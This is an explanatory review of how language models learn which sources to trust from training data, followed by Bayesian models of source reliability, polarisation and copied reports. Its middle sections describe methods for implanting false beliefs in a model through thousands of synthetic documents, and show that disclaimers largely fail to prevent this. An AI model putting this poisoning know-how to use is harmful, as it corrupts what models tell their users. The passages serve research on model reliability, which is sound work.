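The effect depends on how consistently a tag indicates whether a definition is correct. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the share of definitions whose tag matched their accuracy, with the reliable tag on correct definitions and the unreliable tag on wrong ones. At 50%, the tags carried no information, and the model ignored them and relied on whether each definition agreed with the answers it had seen. As the share rose, the model favoured the reliable tag more. At 95%, it internalised *wrong* definitions with the reliable tag more than *correct* definitions with the unreliable one. The tag's good record had outweighed the answers the model had seen about the particular person.

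The effect also depended on word order, and showed up clearly only when the name came last in the definition. When the name came before the alias, the model did very poorly on the direct question about names, regardless of the tag. This fits the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Putting the tag after the alias and the name removed the effect on the direct question and weakened it on the ordinary ones. A label placed after a document may therefore have less effect on how much a model trusts the document than one placed before it.

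Among Pythia models of different sizes, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. This may be partly because the task requires knowing who Socrates was. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in LLaMA-2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. The effect was smaller for questions about films, books and other creative works, where only the largest GPT-Neo showed it. T5-3B, which has a different architecture, gave less clear results and seemed to show no effect for creative works.

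The effect doesn't require pretraining on ordinary text. In a toy version, aliases stood for numbers between 0 and 99, and each question was whether an alias's number was in a list. A very small model trained from scratch still showed the effect, though weakly, and so did an image classifier whose tags were patterns of pixels. These results suggest that neural networks in general can learn which inputs to learn from. They don't show that the effect is large enough to matter among billions of web pages. All the data was artificial, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues list testing on real language models' data as future work.

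### How a tag could change what the model learns

It is odd that a model can learn two sentences equally well and use only one of them. One possible explanation, the gradient alignment hypothesis, concerns the direction in which each sentence changes the model. For any piece of text, the gradient is the direction in the space of parameters that raises the prediction penalty fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way. Let *L*<sub>d</sub> be the penalty on a definition, *L*<sub>q</sub> the penalty on a question about the same person, and *η* the size of the step. A step that improves the prediction of the definition changes the penalty on the question by approximately

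$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_d \cdot \nabla L_q.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without affecting its answers. The hypothesis is that the first stage moves the model to a point where definitions with the reliable tag have gradients similar to those of their questions, while definitions with the unreliable tag have less similar gradients.

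Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this directly. They took a model that had finished only the first stage and computed gradients for the people it had not yet seen. The gradients of definitions and questions were better aligned for the reliable tag. A measure based on the distance between gradients showed no such difference, or possibly the reverse. They attributed this to the reliable tag's gradients being longer.

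The cause of the alignment is less certain. Earlier theoretical work suggests that training on small random batches favours parameters for which different examples have similar gradients, and that larger batches weaken this tendency. The tag effect shrank as the batches grew, and it nearly disappeared when each batch held almost the whole dataset. But the model also did worse on everything else with large batches, so this is weak evidence for the role of batch size.

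Under the other hypothesis, selective retrieval, the model may store definitions with the two tags in slightly different ways and learn in the first stage to retrieve only the useful kind when it answers. New definitions with the reliable tag would then be stored where the model already retrieves from.

To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the tag of an alias's definition from the model's internal activity while it answered a question about that alias. With the usual order of tag, alias and name, the classifiers failed and couldn't even detect whether the alias had ever had a definition. They succeeded when the alias came before the tag, but the tag effect occurs with both orders. The model therefore probably does not check a claim's source when it answers. A weaker version of the hypothesis remains possible, in which the model looks only where reliable definitions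 are stored and retrieves noise for other aliases.

If trust works in this way, it is built into what the model learned and is hard to revise. For example, a developer might discover in 2026 that a news site had been inventing stories since 2022. A person who remembers reading a story there can now doubt it, but a model that absorbed the story and keeps no accessible record of its source would need further training.

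### Two news sources that disagree

In these experiments the two tags never made competing claims about the same person. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested direct conflict with GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about the task each chatbot performs. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no source attached, each agreeing with one of the two sources. Each source's reliability was the share of these descriptions that agreed with it. They then had the model state the tasks of the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the conflicting reports.

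When TechNews was 100% reliable, the model's answer matched it in 98% of cases. The match rate was 100% at 90% reliability and 92% at 75%. At 50%, where the sources were equally reliable, it was 60%, which may be chance in a test of this size or a slight preference for the name TechNews.

If the model had just been copying frequencies, the figure would have been about 75%, not 92%. When only one answer is allowed, the best strategy is to follow the more reliable source every time, and the model nearly did so. But a model that always gives its most likely answer will favour TechNews whether it puts the odds at 55 to 45 or 99 to 1, so the experiment shows which source the model followed, but not whether it trusted that source by the right amount.

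The task also required only recall. Berglund and colleagues tried a harder version in which the model had to behave as the more reliable source described, such as by answering in German, but the early results were inconclusive.

Li and colleagues, whose models preferred newspaper style to social media, ran a similar test in 2024 with LLaMA-2-7B. They opened conflicting biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some of the people, they added unattributed biographies that mostly supported one group, in ratios such as nine to one. They then tested the model on other people, for whom it had one biography from each group and no further evidence. The model favoured the group that the added biographies had mostly supported, but showed almost no preference when they had supported both groups equally.

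This is the closest thing to a replication, and it strengthens the case that models can learn how reliable a named source has been. But Pythia and LLaMA-2 date from 2023, and GPT-3 from 2020. Repeating the main tag experiment would take little compute, since one run takes about six hours on a single graphics processor.

In all three studies, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training data, so this trust has the same weakness as the preference for certain writing styles. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent and lead the model to trust it.

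### Documents marked as false

More troubling evidence comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how to give a model false beliefs on purpose. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, that all treated one false claim as true. They then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on a mixture of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Their 24 false facts ranged from the plausible, such as a golfer refusing to join a rival tour, to the egregious, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. They measured belief by asking the model open questions, setting it practical tasks that depended on the fact, and arguing with it.

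Slocum and colleagues also tested whether reputable sources made the model adopt a claim more strongly. In one version of the documents, they replaced all the people and institutions with well-known, credible ones. Other versions used invented names or removed every sign of authority. None of these changes affected how strongly the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. They present this as a contrast with implicit meta-learning, but the two experiments tested different things. Every document in a given run supported the same claim, so this experiment didn't test whether the model would favor a credible source over a dubious one that contradicted it.

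The researchers then added notices marking the documents as false. A short notice at the top of every document described it as synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarized the false account and identified the untrue parts. Another notice introduced the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The table compares these notices with instructions to pretend.

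| What accompanied the false claim in training | Effect on plausible false facts | Effect on egregious false facts |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice on each document | Little or none | Weaker belief |
| Notice identifying the false parts | Little or none | Weaker belief |
| Short notice in each chat | None | Weaker belief |
| Instruction to pretend, in documents | Weaker belief on some tests | No belief |
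| Instruction to pretend, in chats | No belief | No belief |

When Slocum and colleagues asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models cited the disclaimer and identified the content as false. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama model rated many of the documents as highly synthetic, yet it adopted the claims after training on them. Teaching a model about the technique beforehand, with 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explained it, made no difference either.

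The researchers also tried warning the model after training. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this lowered belief only slightly.

In the successful condition, each training conversation opened with an instruction to the assistant to pretend that the false account was true. The instruction included the account and a statement that it was false. When the researchers removed the instruction at test time, the model answered truthfully. They suggest that training had changed only the part of the model that plays roles, not its ordinary beliefs, but they haven't tested this explanation. The same instruction worked less well when it came before documents.

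In their standard method, Slocum and colleagues put a short tag before each document and, as in metadata conditioning, did not train the model to predict the tag. Models trained without the tag tended to mention the false fact in conversations that had little to do with it. Those trained with the tag did this much less often, but believed the fact about as firmly. A label can therefore teach a model when to mention a claim without affecting whether the model believes it.

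### Why a tag might work where a warning fails

The two lines of research are consistent if a label affects belief only when training has made the label predictive. In the tag experiments, the model saw many cases in which the unreliable tag's claims disagreed with other documents, so relying on those claims made its predictions worse. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the model saw no such disagreement, because all the added documents on the subject supported the false fact. It also still had to predict the false text below each notice word by word, and the easiest way to get better at that is to learn the content.

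A small control experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that the meaning labels already have in English helps a model less than one might expect. Pretraining must include many claims that somebody calls false and that other documents contradict, so "this is false" should be more informative than a random string. The experiment skipped the first stage and trained Pythia on definitions that used "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. The model then gave the right name more often for the "is" definitions. But on questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, it made no more use of them than of the "is not" definitions, so knowing what a negation means evidently doesn't ensure that a model learns less from a negated sentence.

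The amount of training may also matter. As an invented example, suppose that each false document adds 0.001 to a claim's log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the claim, and that a warning removes four-fifths of this effect. Then 40,000 documents add 40 without the warning and 8 with it. With the warning, a plausible claim that starts at −4, or 2%, still ends at +4, or 98%, while a wild claim that starts at −10, or about one in 22,000, ends at −2, or 12%. Real training does not add up so neatly, but the example reproduces the pattern that Slocum and colleagues found. The warnings could have reduced the effect of the false documents without making a visible difference to the plausible facts.

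That possibility can be tested in the range where Slocum and colleagues report that false beliefs usually take hold, somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A warning should make a visible difference there if it weakens each document's influence, but not if the model ignores it. This matters in practice because few myths in real training data have 40,000 documents supporting them and none contradicting them.

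The amount of training doesn't explain why pretending worked, since chats with only a short notice still implanted the plausible facts. Pretending may have worked because the instruction to pretend already contained the false account, so the model could predict the replies from the instruction and had less to store. Similarly, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues put each definition directly before its question, the model learned to use the definitions in front of it and showed no sign of implicit meta-learning. But the longer notice also summarised the false account, and the model still came to believe it, so being told to play a part probably had its own effect.

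A better test would combine the two designs. An experimenter could first train a model on claims that carry a plain-English warning and that other documents contradict, then train it on new claims with the same warning. If the model believed the new claims less, warnings would work as long as the model had first seen other documents contradict claims that carried them. If it didn't, the success of the random tags would probably not carry over to realistic documents.

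### Writing the correction into the text

A developer can train a model to correct false claims, instead of leaving the claims in place with labels meant to make the model discount them. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on truthful data mixed with pairs of false claims and corrections, which made up 5% to 10% of the training tokens. Across four families of open models, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose by 12 points, and the rate at which the models rejected misinformation rose by 30 points.

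In a sense, this is evidence that labelling falsehoods works. However, the model here learns to answer a false claim by correcting it, whereas Slocum and colleagues' models learned to continue the false text. We can therefore infer little from the improvement about the effect of training on a labelled forum post that keeps its original wording.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared the effects of training a model on false posts and on corrected versions of the same posts. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook users falsely claimed that the police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, the corrected posts or unrelated text, then asked for summaries and briefings about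 the fires. After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers asserted arson arrests, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after the unrelated text.

They then varied the number and the legal wording separately. Passages containing "arrests for arson" led to the false assertion in 58% of answers, even when they gave the correct figure of 24. Passages with the wrong figure but the correct legal wording never led to it. Models can evidently learn a false report's story without its numbers, so a note that corrects only the number would leave most of the damage uncorrected.

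This raises a concern about labels that add a source but keep the claim's wording. "A Facebook user wrote that police arrested 183 people for arson" is true, but it contains the same words that taught these models the myth. Under the Scientist AI proposal, a model would also train on such sentences, but not by next-word prediction. Tian and Rizoiu did not test attributed versions of the posts, though these would be simple to add to their design.

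Their other experiments show that a single question can make a model's belief look stronger or weaker than it is. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases. In a game where a fixed rule picked one of eight cities from the model's yes-or-no answers, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements.

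Correcting the model afterwards produced the opposite mismatch. In three runs where false statements had replaced the true ones, further training on true statements brought the preference for the right capital back to at least 96.4%, but the models then picked the right city in 10.8% of games, which is worse than guessing. Models that had received the same further training but had never been trained on the false statements picked the right city in 88.4% of games. When the original training data had contained the true statements next to the false ones, as web text usually does, accuracy in the game after correction was much higher, at 82.7%.

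## Bayes' rule for updating belief and trust together

In the tag experiments, a model's trust in a source was spread through its parameters, so nobody could read it as a number or correct it once the source proved unreliable. If a system stores trust as an explicit probability, people can do both. Bayes' rule gives the effect of one report on a belief when the source's reliability is known. When the reliability is unknown, the system has to estimate it, and the method depends on whether anybody ever finds out which reports were true.

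### Counting the reports that turn out true

Outcome-based updating revises trust in a source by comparing its reports with facts established later. For example, a company can give a new pregnancy test to many women, wait, and record how often it was right. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) point out in *Knowledge through social networks* that certification of medical tests relies on this method, as do assessments of forensic methods and forecasting models.

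Let *x* be the source's reliability, a number between 0 and 1. Since *x* is unknown, the system spreads its belief over all the possible values. A convenient way to do this is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *α* and *β*. Its density at *x* is proportional to

$$x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1},$$

and its mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*). A source of reliability *x* makes a true report with probability *x*, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by *x* for each report that turns out true. This raises *α* by one. A false report multiplies the density by 1 − *x* and raises *β* by one. Learning about the source therefore only requires keeping two counts.

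Suppose the prior for a new drug database's reliability is Beta(1,1), which treats every reliability as equally likely. Pharmacists then check five of its reports and find four true and one false. The last column of the table shows, at each stage, how probable an interaction with a prior probability of 0.30 would become if the database asserted it next.

| Latest checked report | Counts (*α*, *β*) | Mean trust | Belief in the new claim |
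|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| True | 2, 1 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| True | 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| False | 3, 2 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| True | 4, 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| True | 5, 2 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The first few checked reports change the estimate a lot, and later ones change it less. After 100 checked reports, 80 of them true, the counts would be 81 and 21 and the mean 0.79, and one more error would lower the mean by less than 0.01. The method also handles an anti-reliable source, one that is wrong more often than right. If a source starts at Beta(2,1) and its first five checked reports are all false, the counts become 2 and 6 and the mean falls to 0.25. If the source then asserted a claim with a probability of 0.30, that probability would fall to about 0.13.

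One pair of counts is enough only if the source is equally accurate whichever answer is right. The makers of a pregnancy test therefore keep separate tallies for women who are pregnant and women who are not, and divide the rate of correct positives by the rate of false positives. This ratio would be 1 for the website that calls every home remedy harmless.

Rough estimates of a source's reliability are often good enough. Hahn and colleagues note that a person who misjudges reliability will still converge on the truth, given many independent reports, if they correctly judge whether each report counts for or against the claim. The serious mistake is to treat a source that is wrong more often than right as if it were right more often than wrong, or the reverse.

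Outcome-based updating requires someone to learn the truth about enough of the reports. A witness in a murder trial may testify once in a lifetime, about an event that nobody can repeat. Claims about a drug's effects over twenty years take twenty years to check. Indirect cues, such as ways of speaking that tend to accompany lies, can help, but only after someone has compared them with known lies.

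It also assumes that the final outcome is certain. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) point out that people don't directly observe even a pregnancy, but infer it from signs and background knowledge. They still find the distinction between outcomes and other evidence useful in practice, because an unvalidated test and a birth obviously differ. The difference is often smaller for an AI system, because its "outcome" is usually another document, such as a later clinical trial or a published correction, which the system also needs a reason to trust.

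### A source that is either perfect or random

A system without outcomes to learn from can still compare a report with what it already believes. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) opens with an example in which Anna sees a distant acquaintance endorse the claim that vaccines cause autism. Anna doubts the claim, so the endorsement should lower her trust in the acquaintance. If she had thought the acquaintance reliable, it should also make her a little less sure that the claim is false. This is belief-based updating, and experiments by Collins, Hahn and von Gerber suggest people do something similar.

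The simplest formal version comes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who published it in 2003. In their model a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. Let *H* be the claim and *R* the statement that the source is reliable. Anna starts with a belief *h* = *P*(*H*) and a trust *ρ* = *P*(*R*), and treats the two as independent. The last quantity, *a*, is the probability that a randomizer says "yes" to the claim. The probabilities of a "yes" are then

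$$P(\text{yes} \mid H, R) = 1, \quad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not } H, R) = 0, \quad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not } R) = a,$$

where the last holds whether or not *H* is true.

If *H* is true, a "yes" can come from a reliable source or a lucky randomizer, which gives it a probability of *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*a*. If *H* is false, only a randomizer can say "yes", with probability (1 − *ρ*)*a*. Weighting these by *h* and 1 − *h* gives a total probability of *hρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*a*, and Bayes' rule then yields

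$$P(H \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{h\,[\rho + (1-\rho)a]}{h\rho + (1-\rho)a}, \qquad P(R \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{h\rho}{h\rho + (1-\rho)a}.$$

Suppose Anna gives the claim a probability of 0.10, trusts the acquaintance at 0.70 and sets *a* at 0.5. The total probability of a "yes" is 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22. Her belief in the claim rises to 0.085/0.22, or about 0.39, and her trust falls to 0.07/0.22, or about 0.32. If the acquaintance had denied the claim, her belief would have dropped to about 0.02 and her trust would have risen to about 0.81.

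A trust of 0.32 is the probability that the acquaintance is a perfect source, not the share of questions the acquaintance answers correctly. A randomizer with *a* = 0.5 is still right half the time, so the chance of a correct answer to the next question is 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5, or about 0.66, compared with 0.85 before the post.

The result depends heavily on *a*, which Anna has little basis for choosing. If a randomizer asserts a claim like this 10% of the time, the same post raises her belief to 0.73 and leaves her trust at 0.70. At 90%, her belief rises only to 0.29 and her trust drops to 0.21. By the second formula, a "yes" lowers trust only if *h* is smaller than *a*, that is, if the claim is less likely to be true than a randomizer is to assert it.

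Real sources are rarely either perfect or random, and Merdes and colleagues defend the model only as a minimal description of a stranger. The model fails when a source contradicts itself. If the acquaintance first asserts the claim and later denies it, one of the reports must be wrong. A reliable source is never wrong in this model, so Anna's trust drops to zero and her belief returns to 0.10, however many correct statements the acquaintance had made.

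### A source that can be worse than random

Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, uses a model that allows for every degree of reliability, from a source that is always wrong (*x* = 0) through a randomizer (*x* = 0.5) to one that is always right (*x* = 1). Let *τ*(*x*) be the density that the agent assigns to reliability *x*, and let *m* be the mean of that distribution. As before, *h* is the agent's current belief in *H*. When the source asserts *H*, the new belief *h*′ is

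$$h' = \frac{m\,h}{m\,h + (1-m)(1-h)},$$

which is the formula for a source of known reliability with *m* in place of *r*. The new density *τ*′ is

$$\tau'(x) = \frac{x\,h + (1-x)(1-h)}{m\,h + (1-m)(1-h)}\;\tau(x).$$

The fraction's numerator is the probability that a source of reliability *x* would assert *H*, given the agent's current belief in *H*. The density rises at values of *x* that made the report likely and falls at the others.

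If the agent is certain that *H* is true, then *h* = 1 and the fraction becomes *x*/*m*. This is the outcome-based rule for a true report, which raises *α* by one. If the agent is certain that *H* is false, the rule raises *β* by one. If the agent is uncertain, it blends the two updates in proportion to its belief, treating that belief as a partial observation of the truth.

Vallinder and Olsson (2014) derive qualitative rules from these equations in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*. A report raises trust in its source if the agent already thought the claim more likely than not, lowers it if the agent thought the claim less likely than not, and leaves it unchanged if the agent's probability for the claim was exactly 0.5. The report raises belief in the claim if mean trust is above 0.5 and lowers it if mean trust is below 0.5.

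The last rule can produce odd results when a source repeats an unlikely claim. Suppose the agent gives a claim a probability of 0.05, and its trust in the source is Beta(2,1), which has a mean of 0.67. The source asserts the claim three times. The middle columns of the table show the results of applying Olsson's two equations after each report, and the last two columns show the results of applying Bayes' rule to all the reports so far at once.

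| Reports so far | Belief, one at a time | Mean trust, one at a time | Belief, all at once | Mean trust, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.67 | 0.050 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.52 | 0.095 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.104 | 0.43 | 0.136 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.37 | 0.174 | 0.42 |

Under step-by-step updating, the agent trusts the source less each time the source makes the same report, even with no other evidence. The first report raises the agent's belief in the claim, and the second barely raises it. By then mean trust has fallen below one half, so the agent expects the source to be wrong more often than right, and the third report lowers its belief. A fourth would bring belief down to 0.049, slightly below where it started.

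### What step-by-step updating loses

The agent in the middle columns updates step by step, which causes an error that the agent in the last columns avoids. The claim and the source's reliability are independent before the first report but linked after it. If the claim is true, the source was right and is probably good, and if the claim is false, the source was wrong and is probably bad. Step-by-step updating keeps the new belief and the new trust but treats them as independent again when the next report arrives.

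Updating belief and trust jointly preserves the link between them, so belief in the claim can keep rising while mean trust falls. With a Beta(2,1) prior on trust, *n* identical reports multiply the odds on the claim by *n* + 1. The agent would need eighteen reports to raise a claim from 5% probability to even odds, which seems reasonably cautious.

Discarding the link also makes the order of the reports matter. Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in a claim, again with a trust of Beta(2,1), and one source makes three reports for the claim and three against it. Under Olsson's equations, the agent ends at about 0.56 if the favourable reports come first and 0.44 if the unfavourable ones do. The joint calculation gives 0.5 in both cases, as does a fixed level of trust. Merdes and colleagues find it hard to see this order dependence as rational and call the step-by-step agent a naive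 Bayesian.

They also object to the joint calculation. It requires the agent to keep every past report and recompute from its original trust whenever a new report arrives, which they consider unrealistic for people. They further argue that what the agent learns about the source has no effect on its final belief, because the agent calculates that belief from its original trust and the set of reports, without using the revised trust.

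The objection about memory carries less weight for software, which can easily store reports, though the joint calculation requires a lot of computation when many sources report on many connected claims. The objection about idle learning holds for a single claim but not for a source that also reports on other matters. In the Bovens–Hartmann example, suppose the acquaintance next asserts something unrelated that Anna considers a toss-up. At the original trust of 0.70, that report would raise her belief from 0.5 to 0.85. At the revised trust of 0.32, it would raise her belief only to 0.66, and the full joint calculation gives the same answer. A system that reads thousands of claims from the same website would constantly depend on this kind of learning.

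### Simulations with a single source

Simulations can test whether belief-based updating, rational or not, helps in practice, because the programmer knows the truth. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) gave a simulated agent ten reports about one claim from one source. They varied both the source's true reliability and the probability that the claim was true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. For each combination they ran the simulation 1,000 times and measured the squared difference between the agent's final belief and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0.

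The agent that used Olsson's equations started with a belief of 0.5 and a trust distribution of Beta(2,1). For comparison, a second agent kept its trust fixed at 0.66. Merdes and colleagues later added an agent that applied the Bovens–Hartmann equations to one report at a time.

All three agents made nearly the same errors. The two that revised their trust did almost no better than the one that didn't, and von Sydow and colleagues note that Olsson's agent did slightly worse than the fixed-trust agent when the source was right more often than wrong.

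The result for anti-reliable sources was worse. Suppose a source is always wrong, and an agent mildly trusts it and starts with a belief of 0.5 in a falsehood. The first false report raises that belief to 0.67 and leaves the agent's trust unchanged. The agent now expects the second false report, so that report raises both belief and trust. After ten reports, the agent is nearly certain of the falsehood and trusts the source more than it did at the start. Olsson's model can represent a source that is always wrong, but an agent with mild initial trust never concludes that it has found one, because it sees only that the source's reports agree with each other. Starting from a mean trust of exactly 0.5 doesn't help, because the agent's belief would then never change.

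Hahn and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents knew how often claims of this kind were true and used that figure as their starting belief. Trust became more accurate, and when nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all were false, the mean trust of Olsson's agent came close to the source's real reliability, even for anti-reliable sources. The agent's beliefs also became more accurate when the source was anti-reliable, though large errors remained across much of the range.

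With good sources and extreme starting beliefs, however, the same knowledge made Olsson's agent less accurate than it had been without it, and less accurate than the fixed-trust agent. Merdes and colleagues found that the agent relied so heavily on its expectations that it almost ignored the reports. This follows from the equations, because an agent that is nearly certain of the answer is close to the outcome-based case. It can judge the source well but has little left to learn from it about that claim. Trust acquired this way is useful for other claims, which these simulations did not include.

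The amount of initial trust matters too. Vallinder and Olsson describe a "spiral of distrust", in which an agent with a fairly good source receives several wrong reports early. The agent concludes that the source is bad and the claim is false. When correct reports arrive later, it takes them as further errors and becomes more confident in its mistaken conclusions.

Some overconfidence protects against this. Vallinder and Olsson simulated agents that consulted a private source, such as an instrument, and measured how much their average belief in the truth rose. When the source was right 60% of the time, raising the initial trust from an accurate 0.6 to an excessive 0.7 increased that gain by 70%. For sources that were right 70% and 80% of the time, raising trust by the same amount above the accurate level increased the gain by 19% and 9%. The smaller benefit for better sources fits their explanation,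 because better sources produce fewer bad runs, but they caution that diminishing returns to trust as it approaches 1 may account for some of the pattern. Since the updating rule works better when initial trust is too high, it is not a good way to learn how reliable a source is.

### Agents that also listen to each other

People and AI systems usually have more than one source. In the 2024 study, Hahn and colleagues put 30, 60 or 90 agents in a small-world network, in which most links are local but any two agents are only a few steps apart. At each of 50 time steps, an agent had a 10% chance of receiving evidence from the world, which was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. Agents that were more than 80% confident either way sometimes told their neighbours what they believed. Every agent had a twin that received the same evidence from the world but heard nothing from other agents.

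Again, revising trust had surprisingly little effect on accuracy, but it increased polarisation. Hahn and colleagues counted a group as polarised if it contained at least one agent with a belief above 0.999 and another with a belief below 0.001. Groups of isolated agents never became polarised when trust was fixed, but some did when agents revised their trust. Communication produced polarisation even among agents with fixed trust. Combining communication with trust revision had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and this combined effect grew with the size of the network.

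The agents polarised without having loyalties or emotions, because two agents with different histories can take the same report as evidence for opposite conclusions. Suppose both give a claim a probability of 0.5, but one's mean trust in the source is 0.6 and the other's is 0.4. The same "yes" moves the first agent to 0.6 and the second to 0.4. Each then sees the source's next report as confirmation of its own view. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (Henderson and Gebharter, 2021) uses a Bayesian model to show that differences in initial trust can have this effect even if the agents' views on the claim don't influence how they process the evidence.

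The cause is disputed. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) found that groups in Olsson's model polarise under a broad range of conditions, and attributed this to the agents' failure to consider certain higher-order information. In *Why Bayesian agents polarize*, Olsson replies that adding the information doesn't prevent polarisation, and attributes it instead to belief-based updating combined with another feature of the model. The fixed-trust agents can also polarise without revising their trust, so belief-based updating can't be the whole explanation.

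Von Sydow and colleagues tracked groups of 50 agents as they assessed a claim that was always true. When the evidence had a reliability of 0.66, the agents that both communicated and revised their trust approached the truth fastest at first, but communicating agents with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs, the agents that revised their trust had split into opposed camps, and the split was stable because each camp treated the other's reports as evidence for its own view. When the evidence was very reliable, no camps formed, and the agents that revised their trust reached the truth faster.

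The study also predicts that isolated agents with fixed trust would eventually do best. They learn slowly, but no feedback loop can trap them. This conclusion is theoretical, because the simulations stopped before that point.

Communication has similarly mixed results. Hahn and colleagues found that communicating agents became more accurate than their isolated counterparts when the evidence from the world was good, and less accurate when it was poor, since communication spreads whatever information is already in the network. An early advantage could still be useful if a decision is urgent. Von Sydow and colleagues give the example of a tiger in the forest, where reaching a high probability quickly matters more than reaching certainty later.

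### The bootstrapping problem

Better equations would not remove the main difficulty, which is that trust based on one's own beliefs cannot show that those beliefs are right. Suppose a source has asserted a claim *n* times and denied it *k* times. If the claim is true and the source has reliability *x*, the probability of that sequence is

$$x^{n}(1-x)^{k}.$$

If the claim is false and the source has reliability 1 − *x*, each assertion is an error, with probability *x*, and each denial is correct, with probability 1 − *x*. Any series of reports is therefore as probable as it would be if the claim were true and the source had reliability *x*. An agent cannot distinguish a true claim and a source that is right 80% of the time from a false claim and a source that is wrong 80% of the time, however many reports it receives. Only its initial belief and trust can favour one over the other.

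Adding sources or claims isn't enough to determine which sources are reliable. If we flip the truth value of every claim and replace every source's reliability *x* with 1 − *x*, the reports are exactly as probable as before. A system that starts out believing an anti-vaccine forum will find that websites popular on the forum agree with its beliefs and medical journals don't, so it will trust the websites more and the journals less. A system that starts from the medical view will do the opposite, using the same equations and documents. The language models in the tag experiments had a similar problem, because they could check a source only against the rest of their training data.

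The Bovens–Hartmann model appears to avoid this, but only because it assumes that no source is systematically wrong. Under that assumption, a source that keeps saying the same thing will eventually convince the agent, even if the source is a liar. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can accurately estimate a source's reliability without a record of past success.

A single claim whose truth the system knows independently breaks the symmetry, because replacing a source's *x* with 1 − *x* changes the probability of what it said about that claim. The system can therefore use a modest number of checked reports to estimate how far to trust a source, then apply that estimate to claims nobody has checked. This still assumes that the source is about as reliable on unchecked claims as on checked ones, and a source that knows which claims get checked has an incentive to be less reliable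 on the rest. Von Sydow and colleagues mention combining outcome-based and belief-based updating as a subject for future work.

### Ten copies of one report

All of these calculations also need to know which reports are independent. For sources of the perfect-or-random kind, Haenni and Hartmann (2005) give a formula in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* that combines any number of them. Each "yes" multiplies the odds on the claim by the same factor,

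$$\frac{\rho + (1-\rho)a}{(1-\rho)a}.$$

With *ρ* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.5, the factor is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. One report would raise the probability of a claim from 0.10 to 0.17, and ten would raise it to 0.98.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the sources are independent given whether the claim is true, meaning that one source's error does not make another's more likely. If nine of the ten copied the first, the right answer is still 0.17. The system often can't tell whether this happened. Suppose it gives a 10% chance that all ten reports come from one original and a 90% chance that they are independent. The probability of the claim is then only about 0.20, though one might expect it to be close to 0.98.

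This is because ten independent sources of this quality would rarely all agree. Even if the claim were true, the chance that all ten would report it correctly is 0.65 to the tenth power, or about 1.3%, whereas copies always agree. Unanimity is therefore strong evidence of copying, and it raises the probability that the reports share an origin from 10% to about 97%. A little initial suspicion of copying is enough to cancel most of the value of many identical reports. Nine agreeing reports and one dissenting report would be harder to dismiss as copies.

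Copying is only one form of dependence. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025) distinguish three, using the example of investigators reporting on a warehouse fire. Two investigators may work for the same company and share its training and habits, they may both base their conclusions on the same oil-soaked rag, or one may have read the other's report before writing. In each case, the second opinion is generally worth less than one from an investigator with a different background, different evidence and no knowledge of the first report. The same concern applies to AI sources, since two chatbots trained on much the same web pages share both background and evidence.

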